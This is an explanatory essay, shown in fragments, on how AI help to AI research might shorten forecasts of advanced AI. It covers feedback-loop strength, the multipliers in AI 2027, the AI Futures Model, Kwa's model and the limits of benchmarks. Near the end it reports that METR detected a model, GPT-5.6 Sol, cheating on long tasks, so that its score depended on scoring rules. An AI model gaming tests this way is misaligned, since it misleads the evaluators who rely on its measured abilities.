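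The strongest reply to Naam is that the loop can run through better models rather than more of today's, and their usefulness may rise suddenly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points to mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem three years later. He argues that AI research is similar, because models can practise on it and check many of the answers. An estimate of how much AI helped research in 2023 or 2024 would have been a poor guide to 2026, and today's estimate may be just as poor a guide to 2028. The analogy is less convincing for work without a clear score, such as choosing projects.

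Newer evidence also suggests a stronger loop than Naam estimated. He wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, before METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and that AI was probably the main cause. If AI multiplied the company's pace by 1.67 in a year when its models gained 14 ECI points, each point added about 3.7% and the strength of the loop was 0.24. If research drives only half of capability growth, AI must have sped up research by more than that, and the strength was about 0.35. Both figures would be lower if Anthropic's models gained more than 14 points. Taken at face value, METR's result implies that the loop is three or four times too weak for runaway acceleration, rather than five to ten times.

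### What a weak loop still does

A loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still bring advanced AI sooner. Suppose the strength is 0.5. When people make an improvement, the better model contributes another half as much, which contributes another quarter, and so on, until the total is twice what people alone would have achieved. If staff and chips keep growing steadily and the strength L stays constant below 1, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress rises by a factor of

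1 / (1 − L)

compared with no AI help.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.35 | 1.5 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

Growing training compute would add to these gains, since it also makes models more useful for research. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which would add to the gains by paying for more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calibration because it works more slowly, but it makes some of the inputs that the formula treats as external depend on AI too.

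Even if Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is right, algorithms would improve 11% to 25% faster in the long run than they would without AI. As the strength approaches 1, small errors in measuring it cause very large errors in the forecast. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 speeds up progress by about an eighth, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the pace.

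## How much sooner do timeline models put advanced AI?

Suppose a milestone would be T months away if AI gave researchers no help. Better algorithms supply a share s of progress, growth in training compute supplies the rest, and AI makes algorithms improve m times as fast. The wait is then

T / (1 − s + s × m)

If T is 36 months and s is one half, the milestone arrives in 31 months when m is 1.3, in 24 months when m is 2, and in 18 months when m is 3. Tripling the speed of research only halves the wait, because training compute still grows at its old rate.

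The m in this formula is a research speedup. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, which is already a capability speedup, so a forecaster who accepts the estimate should divide T by 2. Using 2 as m would discount the speedup a second time.

T has to describe progress without AI's help, but recent trends include that help. If AI already made research 1.3 times as fast when the forecaster measured the trend, and research later reaches twice its unaided speed, then 36 months at the measured pace shrink to 28 months rather than 24. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, corrected a similar error in its own model in August 2026. The model had treated the current pace as the pace people would achieve alone, which would have made the forecast dates too early as AI's help grew.

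### When the speedup grows

A constant speedup m is a poor assumption if each new model helps researchers more than the last. The table compares a constant m with one whose amount above 1 doubles every year, so that 1.3 becomes 1.6 after one year and 2.2 after two. Algorithms again supply half of progress, and waits are in months.

| Research speedup today | 36 months away, constant speedup | 36 months away, growing speedup | 120 months away, constant speedup | 120 months away, growing speedup |
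|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 31 | 27 | 104 | 56 |
| 2 | 24 | 19 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 60 | 31 |

If the speedup grows, the near milestone arrives another four or five months sooner, and the distant one two and a half to four years sooner. A long forecast therefore depends more on how long the speedup can keep growing than on its size today. The 56-month wait in the top row requires research to run almost nine times as fast by the end as it would without AI, and a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent that.

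### AI 2027 and its multipliers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supplied the numbers for that part of the scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterwards. For each later milestone, they estimated how long people alone would need to reach it and how many times faster AI would make algorithmic progress. They call this research speedup the AI R&D progress multiplier.

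| Milestone | AI can do the work of | Research speedup | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | A researcher far better than any person | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
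| Artificial superintelligence | Experts far better than any person, in every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The forecast thus compresses about 118 years of human research into 13 months. Most of the compression comes from letting the speedup grow. At a constant factor of 5, the four years of work between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher would take almost ten months. In the simulation the factor rises towards 25 along the way, and the median wait is about four months. (Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.)

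Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law. Under that law, research can go 5 times as fast only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took at most a fifth of the original time. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, that work can have taken at most 0.05% of the original time, or one hour of a 2,000-hour working year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did apply this reasoning to the superhuman coder. They guessed that it would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results. At the later milestones AI also chooses the experiments, so human work no longer limits the speed of research, but the supply of chips still might.

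By AI 2027's definition, a company with a superhuman researcher can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast. Forethought's interviewees guessed that the same 900-fold increase in labour would give a speedup of 2 to 20 times. AI 2027's factor of 25 is above that range, so it was already optimistic, and the factors that follow are much larger. AI 2027 therefore assumed that abundant researchers could make up for scarce chips.

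The speedup factors were also judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the factor of 25 mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition. They argued that any such forecast has to, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Their intervals were suitably wide, though readers who remember only the scenario's dates may not realise this. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

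AI 2027 has forecast the years before full automation fairly well so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its original pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this record doesn't support the factors of 25 or 250, because they apply only to AI that nobody has built yet.

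### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group, AI Futures Project, replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous one had, in significant part because the group assumed smaller research speedups before that point. Other changes also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the smaller speedups. This is still one of the most direct comparisons of how much the assumption can matter, because the same forecasters made both models within a year.

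The model tracks *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More effective compute lets AI automate more coding, which speeds up research, and faster research raises algorithmic efficiency. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, AI's research taste surpasses that of the best human researchers, which speeds up progress again.

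The model predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive using an estimate of the effective compute it requires. The forecasters originally made this estimate by choosing a METR time horizon that would correspond to full automation and extending the trend to that point. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa objected that the result depended far too much on one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

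A comparison by the AI Futures Project helps explain why. With Kokotajlo's inputs from April 2026, the model predicted the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2028. Lengthening the current doubling time from 4 months to 4.5, as Lifland preferred, moved the date to October. Kokotajlo also thought an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough for the Automated Coder, while Lifland required 125 years. That is seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model, they delayed the date by only 14 months, to December 2029, because later doublings came faster. If later doublings don't come faster, disagreement about the required horizon can easily change the predicted date by many years.

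The forecasters largely accepted the criticism. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers coding uplift because people disagree less about how much uplift full automation implies.

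A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time of its excess over 1 at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The same calculation gives May 2029 if present uplift is 1.2, and September 2027 if it is 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff poll.

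The doubling time is also hard to estimate. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to colleagues. The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the growth rate much unless it is getting worse. That argument depends on the surveys being comparable, and they aren't very comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different group.

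The methods based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is only weak support, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased.

Readers also objected to the methods. They argued that revenue can rise because customers start more pilot projects, even if AI gets no better, and that a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster may still be useless without a programmer. The AI Futures Project replied in the discussion under the update that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how close AI is to doing all of the coding. That seems right for most of the work but is less certain for the last few tasks, and a company will need engineers until AI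 can do those too.

### A simpler model and a later date

Kwa's own model, from February 2026, has eight parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions. Algorithmic efficiency S grows at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles the effective workforce, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve,

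f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and v sets how steeply automation rises with effective compute. AI never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33 to 2, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He gave labour only 12% to 35% of the weight and compute the rest. He ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges like these, and the median run reached 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output was typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

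Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both that improvements quickly get harder to make and that automation increases slowly as AI gets better. But he describes the inputs as educated guesses and the model as about 15 hours' work. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI did so little research before 2025.

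With each input at the middle of Kwa's range, AI in the model can do 99% of the work in mid-2032. If AI's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, equally capable AI would arrive only about nine months later. The difference is small partly because labour has so little weight in the model that even a tenfold uplift makes research just 1.6 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner. Most of the model's progress comes from more chips, so its date would be in the early 2030s whether or not the speedup grew.

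Kwa doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, though it produces much of the later acceleration in the AI Futures Model. If AI's judgement reduces the number of experiments needed as well as the labour, the estimate of nine months is too low.

### What slower growth in chips would take back

AI companies can't keep multiplying their chip budgets indefinitely. In Kwa's model, staff doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. After that, staff grows by 10% a year, while compute growth falls to twofold a year and then gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. With the same middle values as before, this slowdown delays 99% automation by about seven months, which offsets most of the months gained from AI's growing help.

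The date formula can include this. If training compute now grows at a fraction k of its former rate, counted in doublings per year, the wait becomes

T / ((1 − s) × k + s × m)

If training compute grows half as fast, the 36-month milestone takes 40 months with a research speedup of 1.3. That is longer than the 36 months it would take with no help from AI and the original compute growth. With a speedup of 2, the milestone takes 29 months, compared with 24 if compute growth doesn't slow.

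Research would probably slow as well, because experiments use the same chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Assuming that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, they derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could come seven years later than the simple trend implies. If halving compute growth also halved algorithmic progress, AI would have to triple the speed of research to keep the 36-month milestone on its original date.

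Seven years is probably near the upper end of the possible delay. The model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, and two trends that rose steadily together can't show what would happen if only one slowed. The slowdown hasn't begun at OpenAI, whose compute budget was still growing fast in 2026. A slowdown around 2029 wouldn't delay a milestone reached in 2028, but it could delay one in the mid-2030s by years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so in its model, a milestone that AI doesn't reach early can come much later.

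### How forecasters moved in 2026

Individual forecasts shifted in both directions before anyone had measured a research speedup inside a company. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, put the chance that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029 at about 25%. He then cut it to about 15%, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In April 2026 he raised it to a little below 30%, Redwood Research reported, largely because AI had become so good at big programming tasks that are easy to check. He warned that these guesses might change if he thought about them more.

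A month later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of fully autonomous AI R&D by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Clark could see internal Anthropic results that Greenblatt could not, but he helps run a company whose value depends on fast progress.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Lifland's moved by a similar amount (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their forecasts changed only slightly between then and August. From August on, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, so their dates describe what is technically feasible.

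METR's report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

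They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of R&D tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
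| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The forecasters got the February date by running their unchanged model many times with different inputs and discarding every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs have faster progress, but they also tend to start with better AI. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Filtering therefore gives an earlier date partly because progress is faster and partly because AI has less left to improve.

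Filtering depends on a sound model and an accurate measurement, and both are in doubt here. The runs that passed the filter come from a part of the model that its makers had thought very unlikely, and they could not work out which of their assumptions had failed. METR's range was wide, and the evidence on researcher uplift fits the lower part of it better. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Their own forecasts are more cautious than February. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

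A constant speedup of 1.7 is too small to explain the whole revision. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts Lifland's earlier median for the superhuman researcher at about 2030. If that means the middle of the year, the milestone was 43 months away in November 2026. At 1.7 times the pace he had expected, reaching it would take 25 months, until December 2028. Any date in 2027 also requires that progress keeps accelerating, or that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought. Both are possible, but METR's estimate of the current pace is not direct evidence for either.

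Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that post, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, as long as nobody slows development down. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report and others should have changed their minds months earlier. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so Greenblatt gave his figure of just under 30% before a result came in well above what he expected.

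*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies its criticism of benchmark extrapolations to AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's recent updates. METR's Ajeya Cotra takes the fast scenarios seriously and has said that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. But according to Mother Jones, she also agrees with sceptics that the debate most urgently needs far more and far better concrete evidence.

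## Why does the speedup add uncertainty that benchmarks do not show?

Epoch AI's forecast of the best ECI score in January 2027 has a 90% interval ten points wide. An interval like this comes from fitting a line to past scores:

score = a + b × t + noise

Here t is time, b is the yearly gain, and the noise is the scatter of individual models around the line. The interval allows for that scatter and can also allow for small errors in a and b, but it assumes that b won't change. Collecting more scores narrows the interval but doesn't make b any less likely to change.

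Suppose faster research raised b from 14 points a year to 21. After about nine months, the best score would be 5 points above the old line, near the edge of an interval as wide as Epoch AI's. No one could have predicted the change from the earlier scores.

The pace could also fall. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown before 2030 plausible, for example because of shortages of data or energy. A possible change of pace can make a forecast much less certain while barely moving its central date. Suppose a trend puts a milestone 36 months away, give or take 3 months. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace stays the same, a 30% chance that it rises to 1.5 times the old pace, and a 20% chance that it falls to 0.7 times. The three waits are 36, 24 and 51 months. Their weighted average is 35.5 months, close to the trend's 36, but half of the probability now lies far outside the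 trend's range of 33 to 39 months.

### How uncertain is the wait?

The size of the speedup is uncertain too, because it depends on several quantities that researchers have measured badly. Take a milestone that is 36 months away at the old pace. If AI multiplies researchers' useful output by U, the date formula gives a wait of

36 / (1 − s + s × U^α)

where α is the labour exponent, which sets how strongly research responds to extra labour when the number of chips is fixed, and s is the share of progress that comes from better software. Suppose that U is between 1.5 and 4, α between 0.3 and 0.7, and s between 0.4 and 0.7. These ranges are only illustrative. With middle values of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.55, the wait is 27 months. The table changes one input at a time, then all three together.

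| Input changed | Wait at the low value | Wait at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift (1.5 or 4) | 32 months | 23 months |
| Labour exponent (0.3 or 0.7) | 31 months | 24 months |
| Software share (0.4 or 0.7) | 29 months | 26 months |
| All three | 34 months | 17 months |

Uplift matters most, moving the date by about nine months. If a study narrowed the estimate of uplift to between 2 and 3, that effect would shrink to less than four months. Uplift also changes how much the labour exponent matters. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 brings the milestone three months closer when uplift is 1.5, but nine months closer when uplift is 4. So if AI turns out to be very useful to researchers, the effect of limited computing power will be a bigger source of uncertainty than it is today.

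The example also holds the speedup constant for the whole wait. Allowing it to grow would widen the range further, mostly towards earlier dates.

### Errors that move together

The extremes are more likely if the errors in the three inputs are related. Suppose each range is an 80% interval, with a one-in-ten chance that the value is above the top. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three inputs exceed the top of their ranges is one in a thousand, and the 80% interval for the wait is roughly 21 to 33 months. If a single mistake causes all three errors, that chance is one in ten and the interval is the full 17 to 34 months.

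A single mistake could make forecasters misjudge both the uplift and the labour exponent. If AI's research judgement is better than they think, researchers get more done and need fewer experiments, so both are higher than the forecasters assumed. A forecaster who is optimistic about AI may also choose high values for every parameter.

In Kwa's timeline model for METR, the median date for 99% automation is only 2034 even if improvements get harder quickly (a β of 0.9). Slow automation alone delays the median to 2036 only if AI has to become about 37 times more efficient to go from doing half of research tasks to doing 73% of them. A later date needs both problems at once. The model makes that combination rare because it draws its main inputs independently, but the two could easily occur together if the remaining research tasks are unusually hard for both AI and people. In discussing the model,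 Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than its results.

Errors in uplift and the labour exponent can also cancel out. If a company measures its research speedup directly and gets 1.6, an uplift of 2 implies a labour exponent of 0.68, while an uplift of 4 implies 0.34. Both pairs give the same date, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which is right. Only the software share is still uncertain, which puts the wait between 25 and 29 months. A good measurement of the research speedup is more useful to a forecaster than equally good separate measurements of uplift and the exponent.

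### AI's help may already be in the trend

A forecaster who multiplies a recent trend by AI's speedup may count some of AI's help twice, because the trend may already include it. Suppose a milestone would take 36 months without AI. During the years used to fit the trend, AI's help steadily raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1.5 times the unaided pace, where it will now stay. The true wait is then 24 months. The fitted trend reflects the average pace of 1.25, so extending it gives 29 months, which is five months too long. Multiplying the trend's pace by 1.5 counts the earlier help twice and gives 19 months, which is too short by the same amount.

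One remedy is to start from a trend that ended before AI helped much. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar by taking the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, which predates companies' heavy use of coding agents. But an older trend also leaves out later improvements that did not depend on AI's help, especially reasoning models.

The ECI shows how large the problem can be. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while the best models since September 2024 have gained 14. METR's best guess implies that AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.67. Applying that factor to the old trend gives 10 points a year, which is slower than recent progress, while applying it to the new trend gives 23, which double-counts any AI help already included in the 14. The right figure for a company like Anthropic is probably between the two, but finding it would require knowing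 how much AI helped in each year of the trend.

The correction for AI's contribution is probably small for trends that end in early 2025, because METR's trial from that period found that AI slowed experienced developers down. It could be large for trends that include 2026. Each year of new data therefore makes the trend more current but makes AI's contribution harder to separate out.

### Why a higher score may not mean faster research

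Even if a benchmark trend continued as before, research might or might not speed up. Suppose AI's share of research tasks rises by ten percentage points a year. Under Amdahl's law, going from 40% to 50% raises uplift from 1.67 to 2, but going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. So a steady rise in what AI can do may have little effect on research for years and then a very large one.

Time horizons are hard to convert into a share of research tasks. In METR (2026), Kwa, a main author on the original work, lists their limitations. He explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. For example, if a researcher used to step in ten times for six minutes each and now steps in five times for ten minutes each, the total time spent helping falls only from 60 minutes to 50. Some work also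 isn't worth delegating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure reliability that high. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, and if 2% of them were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

The tasks are also tidier than research. When METR calls a task two hours long, it means two hours for a new employee or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

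*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that benchmarks mostly test AI working alone, although in practice people and AI work together. Some tests also use public material that models may have seen in training. The proposal concludes that scores can show that automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is.

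Benchmarks can still help with forecasting. If their flaws stay the same from year to year, the trend in scores can show how quickly AI is improving. But a forecast of AI's effect on research also depends on how useful AI is at a given time, which benchmarks measure less accurately than the rate of improvement.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

An acceleration would appear first in the newest models, which are also the hardest to measure. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. About a month later, METR (2026) reported that the best models could do almost all of even the larger set.

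In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR said the tests could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that measurements in this range were not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

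The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to almost a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. If the pace of progress had doubled six months before the test, the horizon would have been only 2.6 times longer than expected. A single result with such a wide interval can't reliably detect a change of that size.

The interval also omits some sources of error. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts, so it covers chance differences in which tasks are in the test, but not the choice of curve or errors in the human times. METR (2026) examined both, using Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. One check changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. METR's curve predicts almost certain success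 on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

The human times are noisy as well. About 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, or a factor of four where METR has only an estimate. The longest tasks in the set are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better. Correcting for this might shorten their time horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most reasonable alternative analyses still give results within METR's published intervals, and the choice of tasks is probably a bigger source of error than the analysis.

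Errors in the time estimates for long tasks affect the measured acceleration more than the overall trend. Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If the estimates for those tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The gap is over four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of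 progress at 131 days per doubling. The higher figure was also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests.

METR's longer tasks from November 2026 should help, but such tasks take a long time to design and to try out on people. If AI research speeds up, each new set of tasks will also become too easy for models sooner.

### What forecasters thought in 2025

Forecasters can directly estimate how likely a change of pace is. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes an August 2025 pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and the superforecasters had outstanding records at predicting events in general.

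The main question was how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

Tripling the overall pace of progress, so that six years of it fit into two, is a higher threshold than it may sound. On figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Effective compute therefore grows about 13.5-fold a year, or about six-million-fold over six years. To fit that growth into two years without training compute growing any faster, algorithmic progress would have to go nearly six times as fast. Someone could expect AI to double the speed of research and still think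 a tripling of overall progress very unlikely. Participants did not expect the supply of computing power to accelerate much, and thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked for the same probability, assuming AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR takes this to suggest that seeing AI succeed at such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups.

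The experts' answer is puzzling. Perhaps they already expected AI to reach that level, or perhaps they doubted that it would triple the pace. A median can also stay the same while individual answers move far in opposite directions. The superforecasters' medians are easier to interpret. Someone who gave both median answers, 8% overall and 18% given AI that can do month-long projects, must have put the chance of such AI at no more than 44%, because 18% of any larger chance would exceed 8%.

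Both the experts and the superforecasters thought they would learn little from scores above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected models to reach that level by 2027. But the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

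There were only 18 participants, so a few different answers could easily change the medians, and a few people seem to have understood the questions differently. The answers also came more than a year before METR's study of Anthropic, so they are poor estimates of the chances today, but they are more useful for showing which evidence would change people's minds. Fitting a line to past scores does not give a probability of a tripling, whereas even the more sceptical group put it at about one in twelve.

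### Would measuring uplift give better forecasts?

Kwa argues that even rough estimates of uplift can give much narrower forecasts than time horizons can, because uplift already measures how much AI helps.

Kwa reasons roughly that, under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean that AI did 37.5% of the work. If AI did at most 20% a year earlier, the ratio of its share to people's share rose at least 2.4-fold in a year, from 0.25 or less to 0.6. If the ratio kept growing 2.4-fold a year, AI would do 95% of the work by the end of 2029. Kwa concluded only that the date should fall before about 2045, which still excludes the latest dates forecast from time horizons.

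But the date this calculation gives is sensitive to uplift. Kwa's published range for uplift in January 2026 was 1.33 to 2. If AI's share a year earlier was 20%, an uplift of 2 gives a date in early 2028, while an uplift of 1.33 gives 2040. That 12-year range is narrower than the 21 years by which a single assumption about time horizons could move the AI Futures Model's date, but it is still wide. The calculation also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the S-shaped curve implies.

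One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted that uplift would give much narrower forecasts, because there was so little evidence about its size or growth. He and Kwa agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026. Another participant objected that a narrower forecast isn't necessarily better. If the future is that uncertain, a model with a wide range may be more accurate.

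Time horizons are also easier to compare across models than uplift is, because METR can give every new model the same tasks, while most recent estimates of uplift depend on what people believe about their own work.

Kwa is probably right that uplift is the better quantity to measure. The measurement it replaces is well defined but hard to interpret. Uplift is more relevant, but because it is hard to measure, switching to it has made forecasts only modestly more precise so far. Forecasts based on uplift would clearly improve if companies measured it the same way every few months.

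### The data that would help most

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 things for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several concern the oversight of AI, but others bear directly on the speedup:

| What is unknown | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | Time spent on each kind of work; trials with and without AI | Privacy; people change which tasks they do |
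| Labour exponent | Spending on staff and on each use of compute; trials that vary both | Secrecy; research output is noisy |
| Software share | Compute needed to reach a fixed score each year; training compute of new models | Secrecy; the answer may depend on scale |
| AI's help in past trends | Repeated studies of uplift | Little evidence from before 2025 |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that automatically records how researchers divide their time. They think it would be easier for companies to report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute between activities, and what share of R&D spending goes to compute instead of staff. A rising share for compute could be a sign of automation, but it could also mean the company is training larger models, so they recommend looking at several measures together. If agents used more compute and researchers spent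 less time coding, but the compute needed to reach a given score fell no faster than before, AI would be doing more of the work without speeding up progress.

Secrecy need not prevent this, because companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry totals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends an analysis of how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a company.

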